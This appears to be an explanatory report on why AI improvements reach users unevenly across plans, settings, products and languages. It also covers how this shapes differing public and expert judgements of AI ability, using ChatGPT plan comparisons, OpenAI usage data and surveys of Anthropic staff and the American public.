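# How unevenly AI improvements reach people, and how that affects judgements of what AI can do

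## Why the same improvement in AI reaches people differently

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write, translate and produce computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and build products on them. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. The leading companies release new models every few weeks or months. In everyday speech, people call all of this "AI", along with the search summaries and customer-service bots that many people encounter without choosing to use a language model.

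Because one name covers so many systems, people easily misunderstand each other when they discuss AI. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Many people, he added, had let one session with ChatGPT's free version define their view (Axios, *The three realities of AI*, 2026). He said he spent 16 hours a day giving orders to swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Price explains part of the difference between his experience and that of someone who has tried the free version once. The rest arises at other stages between the laboratory and the user.

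### From the laboratory to the user

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main rounds of training. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. Rewards are easy to give in mathematics and coding because a computer can check a sum or a piece of code automatically, and these are among the subjects where recent models have gained most. Improvements are therefore uneven from the start, and someone who wants help with a difficult letter to a relative may get little from them.

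The developer then decides who may use the new model. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to chosen organisations or release it to everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, began as a restricted preview for trusted partners and selected organisations, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. A "frontier model" is the most capable model at a given date, but during such a preview the term is ambiguous unless the writer says whether it includes models that the public cannot use. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of thousands of research papers that test language models, counts only public ones.

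Most people use AI models only through products. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes and abilities with a chat window, web access and other software. A deployment is a model in a particular product or service, as a company offers it to particular users. ChatGPT is one deployment, and an airline's customer-service bot that runs on the same model is another. A plan is a user's level of access to a product, such as free, $20 a month or $200 a month, and it often determines which model they get.

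Companies that host the same AI model may serve it with "materially different capabilities", as government AI institutes warn evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found an example when it tested GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort, through several hosting companies. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that an intermediary service failed to pass the setting correctly to one host, Amazon Bedrock, so all three levels performed the same there. A customer using that setup would have got no benefit from choosing a higher level.

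That setting is one part of a configuration, which is the set of conditions under which a model runs. A configuration includes whether reasoning is on or off, tools, web search, the wording of the request (the prompt), the surrounding software and the computing budget. In a reasoning mode, the model works through a problem at length before answering, which costs more. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a strained justification for every line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had some reason to think AI was bad at riddles.

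Less visible settings also affect results. Epoch AI found that changing only the software around a model changed scores on a programming benchmark (a standard test) by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models did about 25% better on software tasks with a computing budget of ten million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than with one million. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A larger budget, like better training, therefore helps people who use AI for programming more than those who use it for healthcare.

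Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word more broadly, because evaluators may instead want to measure how a model performs in ordinary use. To get the best performance, evaluators may generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. These techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Hardly anyone at home uses them, so a model will usually perform better in a test with strong elicitation than it does for a person who types one short question.

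How well AI works for people also depends on their language. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those with few digital resources. Practice may also matter. Anthropic found in March 2026 that experienced users of its models attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often, Axios reported. This does not prove that practice made them better, since people who get good results early are the most likely to keep using the models.

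OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them the "capability overhang". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) compared people on the same $20 plan and found that heavy users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much model reasoning as the median user. OpenAI attributes the overhang to differences in access and in people's ability and incentive to use the tools. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), called such talk "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". On his view, people may leave the stronger features alone because they have no use for them. OpenAI's measure cannot show which explanation is right, because a person with only easy questions and a person who does not know how to ask hard ones both count as light users.

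A result, such as a refund, a repaired program or a sensible decision about seeing a doctor, comes only after all this. Users gain nothing from a good answer if they misread or disbelieve it, and trusting a fluent but wrong answer does harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model did together.

Modest losses at many points could leave little of the original improvement. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine features of a test, including the reasoning mode and the tools. If each feature independently kept 95% of the best performance, 63% would remain overall (0.95⁹). At 90% each, 39% would remain. They call independence a simplification, because in practice one feature can make up for another. The figures therefore illustrate how losses multiply and do not measure what any actual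 user loses.

### Four kinds of claim

People who disagree about what AI can do are often making different kinds of claims. In a made-up example, they might disagree about whether AI can find a mistake in a payslip.

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case claim | Whether some system can do a task under favourable settings | "With reasoning on and the tax tables uploaded, the best chatbot on sale can find the mistake." |
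| Typical-use claim | How well the product most people use does the task, at a stated date | "In March 2026 the free chatbot that most people used missed the mistake half the time." |
| Outcome claim | What people achieve when they use a system | "Workers who check their payslips with a chatbot recover no more money than workers who check alone." |
| Class-level claim | "AI" or "language models" as a whole, on the strength of tests of particular models | "AI can't read a payslip." |

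The best-case, typical-use and outcome claims could all be true at the same time. The best chatbot finds the mistake, the commonly used one often misses it, and workers who learn of it may never write to the payroll office. The class-level claim is harder to judge because nobody has said which systems it covers.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe how a finding about one model can turn into a claim about AI in general. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and by then outdated model, on medical diagnosis, with no reasoning, tools or web search. Their summary says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who sees the headline concludes that AI is no use for diagnosis. The doctor's inference is reasonable given the headline, which leaves out which system was tested and how.

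People can just as easily overestimate what AI can do from one excellent score, and some well-known measures record best cases on purpose. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score per model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest score that the model reached under any settings, in order to capture the upper end of its capabilities. This makes the index useful for tracking how far the frontier has moved, but someone who uses it to judge the free chatbot on their phone will expect too much.

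### A worked average

Some arithmetic with invented scores shows how far apart two correct statements about "AI" can lie. Suppose that the best publicly available system solves 90 of 100 tasks and the free default solves 55. Suppose also that one user in 18 pays, or about 5.6%, which is the share implied by the 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). If everyone who pays uses the best system and everyone else uses the free default, the average user's system solves

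(1/18 × 90) + (17/18 × 55) ≈ 57 tasks.

In this example, "AI solves 90%" is true of the best system, and "AI solves 57%" is true as an average across users, although no single user has a system that solves 57%.

| Invented scenario | Best system | Free default | Average user's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 55 | 56.9 |
| Only the best system improves, by 6 | 96 | 55 | 57.3 |
| Only the free default improves, by 6 | 90 | 61 | 62.6 |
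| The best system improves by 6 and the free default reaches the old best | 96 | 90 | 90.3 |

When the best system goes from completing 90% of tasks to 96%, a subscriber who gives it 100 tasks sees failures drop from ten to four, a large change for anyone who relies on it at work. The other 17 of every 18 users still see 45 failures per 100 tasks, so the average success rate across all users rises by only a third of a percentage point. A free user who reports that AI has not improved and a subscriber who reports rapid progress are both describing their own experience correctly.

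The same six-point improvement to the free default would raise the average by 5.7 points, or 17 times as much. Progress at the frontier can also reach free users late and all at once. If the company later gives everyone a system as good as its previous best, most users see a large improvement in a month when the frontier may not have advanced.

The result assumes that everyone who pays uses the best system under the best settings. If only half of them did, and the rest were no better off than free users, the average would fall to about 56. The calculation also counts people rather than tasks. If each subscriber gave the systems five times as many tasks as each free user, the systems would solve about 63% of all the tasks they were given. An average can therefore mislead if its author doesn't say whether it is taken over people or tasks.

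Each of the following cases raises three questions. Which model did people get, on which plan, with which settings, in which language and when? What did they, or those who wrote about them, conclude? And what kind of claim does the evidence support: one about the best case, typical use, people's outcomes or AI as a whole?

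## ChatGPT: free plans, paid plans and how deeply people use them

The model a ChatGPT user gets depends mainly on their plan. Besides its plans for companies and universities, OpenAI offers a free plan, a cheap subscription called Go, Plus at $20 a month, and Pro at $100, $200 or $500 a month. OpenAI names its models by size. Luna is the smallest and cheapest, Terra is in the middle, and Sol is larger. OpenAI recommends Astra, released in September 2026, for the hardest work.

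### What each plan included in late 2026

The table shows what individual users got in the autumn of 2026. It combines OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from the end of October, with the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| | Free and Go | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chat model | Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
| Reasoning in chat | A Think button, which also uses Luna | Medium and High levels | Medium, High and Extra High levels, and a Pro setting that uses GPT-6 Astra |
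| Limits | None on ordinary text chats, but limits on files, images and other tools | Limits on reasoning | Higher limits, with a weekly one on the Pro setting |
| Codex, an agent for programming | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With models up to GPT-6 Astra | With models up to GPT-6 Astra |
| Work, an agent for long tasks | Not on the web or phones | Yes | Yes |
| Dots, agents that keep working between conversations | No | Not yet | Yes, in some countries |
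| Voice | A smaller voice model | The full voice model, up to 3 hours a day | The full voice model, 15 hours a day at $100 and unlimited at $200 |

OpenAI's documents conflict on which version of Luna free users have. According to the release notes, GPT-6 Luna was to start reaching them on 8 October, but the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna about three weeks later. Either version is the smallest model in its family, and the Think button only gives that model more time.

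Subscribers moved further ahead in November. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 had reached Plus, Pro and business users, and that OpenAI had given no date for Free and Go. The new model made up facts much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had earlier reported errors. On other factual questions, and on hard medical, legal and financial ones, its error rate was about the same. OpenAI cautioned that these tests do not show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in everyday use. A subscriber who mostly asks about tax or symptoms may therefore have noticed little improvement.

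The difference is clearer with agents. In August OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a version of Work that can sign in to websites, and suggested using it to book an appointment at a motor vehicle office or look up the cost of a blood test on an insurer's site. Free users could not delegate such tasks on the web or on their phones. This gap may last. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expects OpenAI always to offer a free chatbot, but in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) he did not promise a free version of the personal assistant that he thinks will succeed it. Dots, the closest thing to that assistant, became available to Plus subscribers in December but were still missing from the free plan.

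Paying subscribers do not always get the newest model. OpenAI says it automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once they use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, so they may then be using an older model than someone who pays $20. Allowances can also shrink without an announced change of plan. In late November OpenAI found that it had been undercounting people's use of GPT-6.2, and after it corrected the error, subscribers reached their limits much sooner (heise online's *OpenAI korrigiert Abrechnungsfehler* (2026)).

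### How the free plan changed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added software that sent harder questions to a reasoning model. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Most of the increase probably came from the software choosing the reasoning model for users.

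OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users between models on 11 December 2025. They would get the quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted "to maximize choice"; Gizmodo attributed the change to cost. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching until 14 September 2026. Choosing by hand is a real obstacle because, as The Decoder pointed out, users had largely ignored the menu for switching models. Even a long-time user who never opens it can see only ChatGPT's quickest answers.

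In other respects the free plan improved a great deal during 2026. In May OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for everyone but reserved the full GPT-5.5 for paying customers, NDTV reported. Free users could send GPT-5.5 Instant only ten messages every five hours before being switched to a weaker model. Plus subscribers could send it 160 every three hours, OpenAI said at the time. Over 24 hours, those limits come to about 48 messages for free users and 1,280 for Plus subscribers, which makes the paid allowance about 27 times as large.

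In August OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of both new models on financial, medical and legal questions that call for factual detail. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol, the subscribers' model. On this test, free users got about nine-tenths of the improvement that subscribers did (62 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.91).

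That is the best evidence that free plans are catching up, but OpenAI ran the test itself and did not publish the underlying error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the old default got one answer in five wrong or one in fifty. The test also did not cover programming or long tasks. The Decoder described the August change as more chats with a weaker model, which is fair if the comparison is with Sol. Luna is the smallest model in its family (Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026)) and cheap enough for OpenAI to give away without a limit. A week before giving it to free users, OpenAI had cut the price it charges developers for Luna by 80% (TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026)).

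The gap between free users and subscribers varies by month and by task. In October, free users were due to get a small version of GPT-6 one day after subscribers got a larger one. In late November, they were waiting for GPT-6.2 with no release date. The gap may be small for a factual question, but free users may have no comparable product for a job that takes an agent an hour.

### How many people pay

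OpenAI's figures for subscribers do not all count the same people.

| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Share | Who is counted as paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 35 million | About 700 million | About 5% | Plus and Pro |
| February 2026 | Over 50 million | Over 900 million | About 5.6% | Consumer plans |
| February 2026 | Over 59 million | Over 900 million | About 6.6% | Consumer and business plans |
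| December 2026 | Over 100 million | About 1.2 billion | About 8.3% | Consumer and business plans |

The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), with the number of weekly users calculated from the percentage. The February figures, including over 9 million paying business users, come from Search Engine Land, and the December figures come from Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Faisal warned against comparing December's 100 million with February's 50 million, because only the December figure includes businesses. With February's business users added for a fairer comparison, the number of paying users rose by roughly 70% in nine months, and their share of all users rose by less than two percentage points. OpenAI has not said whether the new total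 includes education accounts, which could account for some of the rise.

Only about 3% of US households were paying for any AI service in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures that Michigan Public reported in June. The number of paying households had grown by about 10% in a year. The institute counts payments by the bank's own customers. Its 3% figure excludes subscriptions that employers pay for and includes households where nobody uses AI, so it should be lower than the share of ChatGPT users who pay.

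In all these figures, paying users are a small minority. Turley thinks OpenAI could quadruple the number of subscribers but still expects them to remain a minority. A claim about typical ChatGPT use in 2026 is therefore mainly about the free plan, at least if use is counted by person rather than by task.

### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy posted about the growing gap in understanding in April 2026, before free users had Luna or unlimited chats. He complained about people who judge AI by free ChatGPT. He thought many of them had tried it at some point in 2025, so their opinions were based on a model that was outdated as well as free.

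Karpathy added that a subscription alone would not change their minds, because recent progress had been greatest in technical subjects. He gave two reasons for this. The first is that technical work can often be checked automatically during training. In an earlier remark, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, Karpathy said that for a model to practise a task this way, it must be able to start again from the beginning, make a great many attempts and have each one scored automatically. A program that must pass a set of tests meets all three conditions, but a letter of condolence fails the last because nothing can score it reliably. The second reason is that businesses pay well for help with programming, so AI companies put more of their staff to work on it. Someone who pays $200 a month and asks for recipes and travel tips may therefore see little of the improvement.

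According to Karpathy, the people most impressed by AI both pay for the best agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. He thought that they and the people laughing at free ChatGPT were talking past each other, and that both groups were describing something real. In this report's terms, the first group makes a best-case claim about programming agents and the second makes a typical-use claim about a chatbot, and the two claims conflict only when each group calls its own system "AI".

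Karpathy based his first premise on what he was reading on social media, and he gave no count of how many sceptics had only ever used a free version. The premise is plausible, since more than nine in ten users did not pay, but it would take surveys to establish whether access explains opinion. The premise about technical subjects has mixed support. GPT-6.2's unchanged error rate on hard medical, legal and financial questions fits it, but the August test fits less well, because faulty answers on those same subjects fell by around two-thirds. Progress in those subjects may be harder to see. A programmer knows at once when a program that used to fail now runs, whereas someone who never noticed the errors in ChatGPT's pension advice will not notice that there are fewer of them.

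Karpathy's views show how quickly a judgement can go out of date, even for an expert with full access to the best tools. In October 2025 he defended his verdict that programming agents had been unhelpful on nanochat, a project of his that trains a small chatbot from scratch, because they kept misreading its unusual code. By February 2026 he wrote that such agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". If he had stopped trying them in October, his opinion would have been wrong four months later.

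His example of a weak product was ChatGPT's voice mode. People had been sharing videos in which it fumbled simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the car has to be present. At the same time, he wrote, OpenAI's best paid version of Codex could spend an hour reorganising a whole codebase. Willison attributed part of the contrast to voice mode running on a model from the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. When asked, voice mode gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended. A model's statement about itself is weak evidence, but the date fits. Willison observed that voice mode was far from the cleverest AI, although people naturally assume that the one they can talk to is.

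The car-wash videos are outdated evidence about ChatGPT's voice feature, because OpenAI has replaced the model they show. On 8 July 2026 it moved the feature to GPT-Live-1, with a smaller version for free users. Since 9 September the feature has been able to pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the plan, and an updated voice model followed in October. Free users still get the smaller version. But the July release left out companies and universities at first, so for a time people with free accounts had a newer voice model than employees whose firms paid for ChatGPT.

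### The capability overhang

Karpathy compared people who had different products. OpenAI's earlier report on the capability overhang, from January 2026, covers ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all had access to reasoning models and tools on the same terms. It measures how deeply they use ChatGPT by counting the tokens the model uses for reasoning, since harder questions usually require more of them. OpenAI calls each person's total their use of "thinking capabilities".

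The sevenfold gap between heavy and median users is for a whole month. The gap per message was almost threefold, so the rest must come from sending more messages, roughly 2.3 times as many if the same people rank highest on both measures. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as much per message, even though the count left out Codex, the main tool of its engineers. But the employee figure is an average and the subscriber figure is a median, and a few very heavy users can raise an average a lot. Employees of an AI company also have unusual reasons to use its product.

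Among employees who used ChatGPT through a company's Enterprise plan at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, even though they had access and, presumably, work to do. Still, 86% had tried reasoning at least once, so lack of awareness cannot fully explain light use.

The sevenfold figure compares typical users with heavy users, not with what the tools can do, so it does not measure the overhang as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the figure does not capture the tools' true ceiling. If every subscriber used ChatGPT as the median one does, the ratio would fall to one, but the overhang would be just as large. It is also hard to say whether a sevenfold difference is large, because most activities have a few enthusiasts and OpenAI offers no comparison with, say, how unevenly people use spreadsheets.

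Token counts measure how much work a model does, which can differ from how much the user benefits. A person who asks a vague question three times may use more tokens than one who asks it well once. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it advertised better results "with fewer output tokens" (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If that saving extends to reasoning, people who switch to the better model and use it the same way will appear to be using AI less deeply. In January, ChatGPT could still start reasoning automatically for Plus subscribers, so OpenAI's count included some reasoning that users hadn't chosen. The report's closest evidence of benefit is a survey of 9,000 workers in almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers estimated their own savings, and people with more suitable work may both use more features and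 save more time.

Across more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most on average, ahead of those in many richer countries. Vietnam and Pakistan also ranked near the top for using agents. Differences were large for programming, where users in Singapore sent more than three times as many messages as the average user in a typical country. They were smaller for looking things up and for creative media, where the leading countries were only 46% ahead. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, took the results to mean that some countries "are already using AI to solve harder problems", whatever their resources.

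Differences in who subscribes could explain much of this. Twenty dollars is harder to afford in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so Pakistani subscribers are likelier to be people who need ChatGPT for demanding work. OpenAI acknowledges this in its note on methods. The effect can be large. Suppose two countries have identical users, and in each country two of every hundred are heavy users who need 100 units of reasoning a month, while the rest need 20. In the rich country, the two heavy users and eight others subscribe, so the average subscriber uses (2 × 100 + 8 × 20) ÷ 10 = 36 units. In the poor country, only the two heavy users think a subscription is worth the price, so the average is 100. Subscribers in the poor country appear to use AI nearly three times as deeply, although the two populations use it for the same things. OpenAI's figures may partly reflect real differences in work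 and skill, but an average over subscribers cannot separate these from the effect of price, and it is weak evidence about Pakistanis in general.

OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments training, school programmes and data centres, and the report presents these as ways to close the gap. A single subscriber pays $20 however much reasoning the answers take, so heavier use costs OpenAI more, but the company gains if heavy users stay, move up to Pro or persuade their employers to buy. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but OpenAI chose the measure, and the usage records behind it are private. People who pay the same price for the same plan use very different amounts of computing, and this is the finding that needs least interpretation. A subscriber's opinion of ChatGPT may therefore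 rest mostly on quick answers, even when the plan includes much more.

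## What surveys show about experience and opinions of AI

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about what it would do next. The comparison comes close to a test of Karpathy's view that many people underrate AI because they have used only weak versions of it. If he is right, people who work with the best models all day should rate AI's present abilities far higher than everyone else does.

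### The American public and Anthropic's staff

Employees at Anthropic have a very different experience of AI from most US employees. Only 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to a study by Gallup and two partners described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

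*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff. Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The question was about what would be technically possible, regardless of whether any company would use AI for the task. Other questions were about respondents' own work.

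| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average, among those with jobs | 75% on average |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% yes, among those with jobs | Over half yes |
| Does a task take a quarter of the time or less with AI? | 26% yes, among those who use AI at work | 59% yes |
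| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by entering each person's answers into an economic model. Beliefs about how much time AI saves explained more of the difference in growth than any other set of answers.

The two surveys differed in ways that affect the comparison. The polling company Morning Consult questioned members of the public who had signed up to an online panel, so the sample left out adults who don't use the internet. The public could answer "don't know", whereas staff could only answer the question or skip it. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from that question's results. Including them would lower the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated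 its survey in September with 7,613 adults, that share had risen from 39% to 44%, while the implied growth rate had barely changed.

These differences are too small to explain a gap of 52 points, and the agreement about the present is still a problem for the simple version of Karpathy's argument. If it were right, people whose only chatbot is weak would conclude that AI is weak and say so when a pollster asks what it can do now. On average, the public did not say this. People may have learned what AI can do from the news or from a colleague. The question was also about any AI, so respondents did not have to base their answers on the chatbot they use.

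The agreement is still limited evidence. Even a small free model can write a routine email, so people with good and bad access should give the same answer about the easiest tasks. Two groups can also agree because both are wrong, or because people who overrate AI cancel out those who underrate it. Someone who knows that AI can analyse data may not know how much of their own job it could do.

The results better fit a different version of the argument, in which people with weak tools may know roughly what AI can do without having felt how fast it changes or how much time it can save. Staff at Anthropic have felt both. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that those in non-technical jobs each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. Anyone who has watched their own work change that much in nine months has some reason to expect more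 such change by 2030.

In further support of this view, Sacher and colleagues found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in each group. They infer that the public and the staff reason about the labour market in much the same way but have had different experiences of what AI can do.

But experience is only one possible cause. People who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they have a stake in its success. Much of the company's work is programming, where AI saves unusual amounts of time, so a nurse with the same tools might still report smaller savings. A single survey cannot separate the effect of what staff learned at Anthropic from the effects of their earlier beliefs and the kind of work they do.

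### Ability, progress and approval

Dislike of AI is easy to mistake for doubt that it works. Axios separates "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots, from "resisters", who understand it and want no part of it. Better access might change a doubter's mind but leave a resister's opinion unchanged or even harden it. Pollsters can distinguish the two groups only by asking separately what people think AI can do, how fast they expect it to improve and whether they welcome it.

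Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) covers 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom the polling company YouGov surveyed in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks "today", then said how much AI involvement they would want in those tasks in their own job. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Even for service and support, the lowest-rated task, 44% thought so. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work on the tasks where they rated it highest, such as research and data analysis.

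These ratings date from before most free users had anything like the models of 2026, and before the change in programming agents that impressed Karpathy. If weak products were making the public underrate AI, it should have shown in late 2025. Many respondents may even have overrated AI, since a chatbot that summarises research fluently can seem more reliable than it is.

Even so, across the 14 tasks, people were more willing to accept AI where they thought it was more capable. That comparison is between tasks, so it does not show that a person who comes to think AI is more capable will also become more willing to accept it.

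Other polls find the same mixture of belief and unease. According to Pew Research Center figures reported by Axios in 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years. The first figure suggests that most Americans don't think AI has stalled, but it is weak evidence of what they think AI can do, because some may have meant that companies were adding it to products too fast, whatever its quality.

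Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore asks about general attitudes and often lets people answer "Not sure", which around a fifth do on some questions. Such polls measure approval well but are less useful for finding out whether the public knows that an AI agent can now book an appointment or repair a program.

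People can also be pleased with their own use of AI and worried about everyone else's. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 national poll by Elon University. Most people were positive about their own use, saying chatbots had helped them learn new things or given them better advice than they might have had from friends or family. But 69% of adults said AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% said it would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing human beings in most tasks. The worry about purpose makes sense only if AI becomes good at most tasks.

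The same poll found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Gallup's figure of 28% covers employees, and Pew's "nearly half" is the share of adults who use chatbots at all. These figures depend heavily on how the questions are worded, so readers can't apply a comparison of "users" with "non-users" from one poll to another without checking who counts as a user.

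### Whether using AI changes people's opinions

In the YouGov survey, frequent users of AI were less worried about it. Of people who used AI at work every day, 54% feared that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Similarly, 46% of daily users at work feared becoming mentally dependent on AI, compared with 62% of people who never used it there.

Anthropic suggests several explanations. Experience may teach people to use AI to help with their jobs, or it may show them its limits. If it shows them its limits, they worry less because they are less impressed, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Karpathy's argument. The causation may also run the other way, with people who fear AI avoiding it.

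The people who use AI most were already different from the rest of the public. About 6% of Americans used it daily both at work and in their personal lives, and nearly two-thirds of this group called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. They were less worried about every harm listed in the survey, from misinformation to terrorism, which suggests a general outlook more than something they learned from using a chatbot. Greater exposure to AI also doesn't always go with less worry. People with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more with what AI does, were nearly ten points more worried about job losses than people with a high-school education or less.

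Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the users of its Claude models who reported the largest speed-ups were more concerned about losing jobs to AI. This need not contradict the YouGov results. Anxious people may avoid AI, which would make users calmer on average, while users who see it finish a day's work in an hour may worry that it could do their job. Experience of a strong product can raise someone's opinion of AI's ability and still lower their enthusiasm for it.

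Only one of these surveys is directly relevant to whether experience affects expectations of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude users how they use AI and what they expect from it. The Decoder reported that about half said AI could already handle half of their work. Employed US adults, on average, expected AI to be able to cover only 28% of working time by 2030. People who use a good product seem to believe it can do more of their own job, even if they would agree with the public about a list of general tasks. But people whose work suits Claude are also the most likely to use it.

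Experience made much less difference to how fast these users expected AI to progress. Anthropic called their expectations "strikingly consistent" across groups. This is evidence against the idea that long practice makes people expect rapid improvement, and it makes the difference between Anthropic's staff and the public harder to explain. The evidence is limited, however, because all the respondents used Claude. Even the beginners may have had a better impression of AI than someone who tried a free chatbot once in 2025.

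None of these surveys can show that access affects opinions, because the respondents chose whether and how much to use AI. An experiment could test this by giving a paid plan for two months to a random half of several thousand people on free plans, and asking everyone the same questions before and after. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in outlook and occupation, so a later difference between them would be due to the plan. A cheaper test would be to show a random half a short demonstration of a strong agent. This could reveal whether people had underrated what the best AI can do, but it might not change their opinion of the product they use at home, which might already be correct.

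### Driverless taxis, which only some cities have

Anyone with $20 can try a better chatbot, but people can ride in a driverless taxi only in certain cities. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs these taxis in some American cities, and people elsewhere know them mainly from the news. Surveys of confidence in driverless cars, such as the market researcher J.D. Power's robotaxi study, therefore compare people who have ridden in one with people who have not.

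People who have ridden in driverless cars could trust them far more than non-riders do, even if riding changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 200 of a city's 1,000 adults already trust the cars, and that 100 of those 200 try one, as do 40 of the other 800. Of the 140 riders, 100 (71%) trust the cars, compared with 100 (12%) of the 860 non-riders. The gap of about 60 points comes entirely from who chose to ride. A survey comparing paid and free chatbot users has the same weakness.

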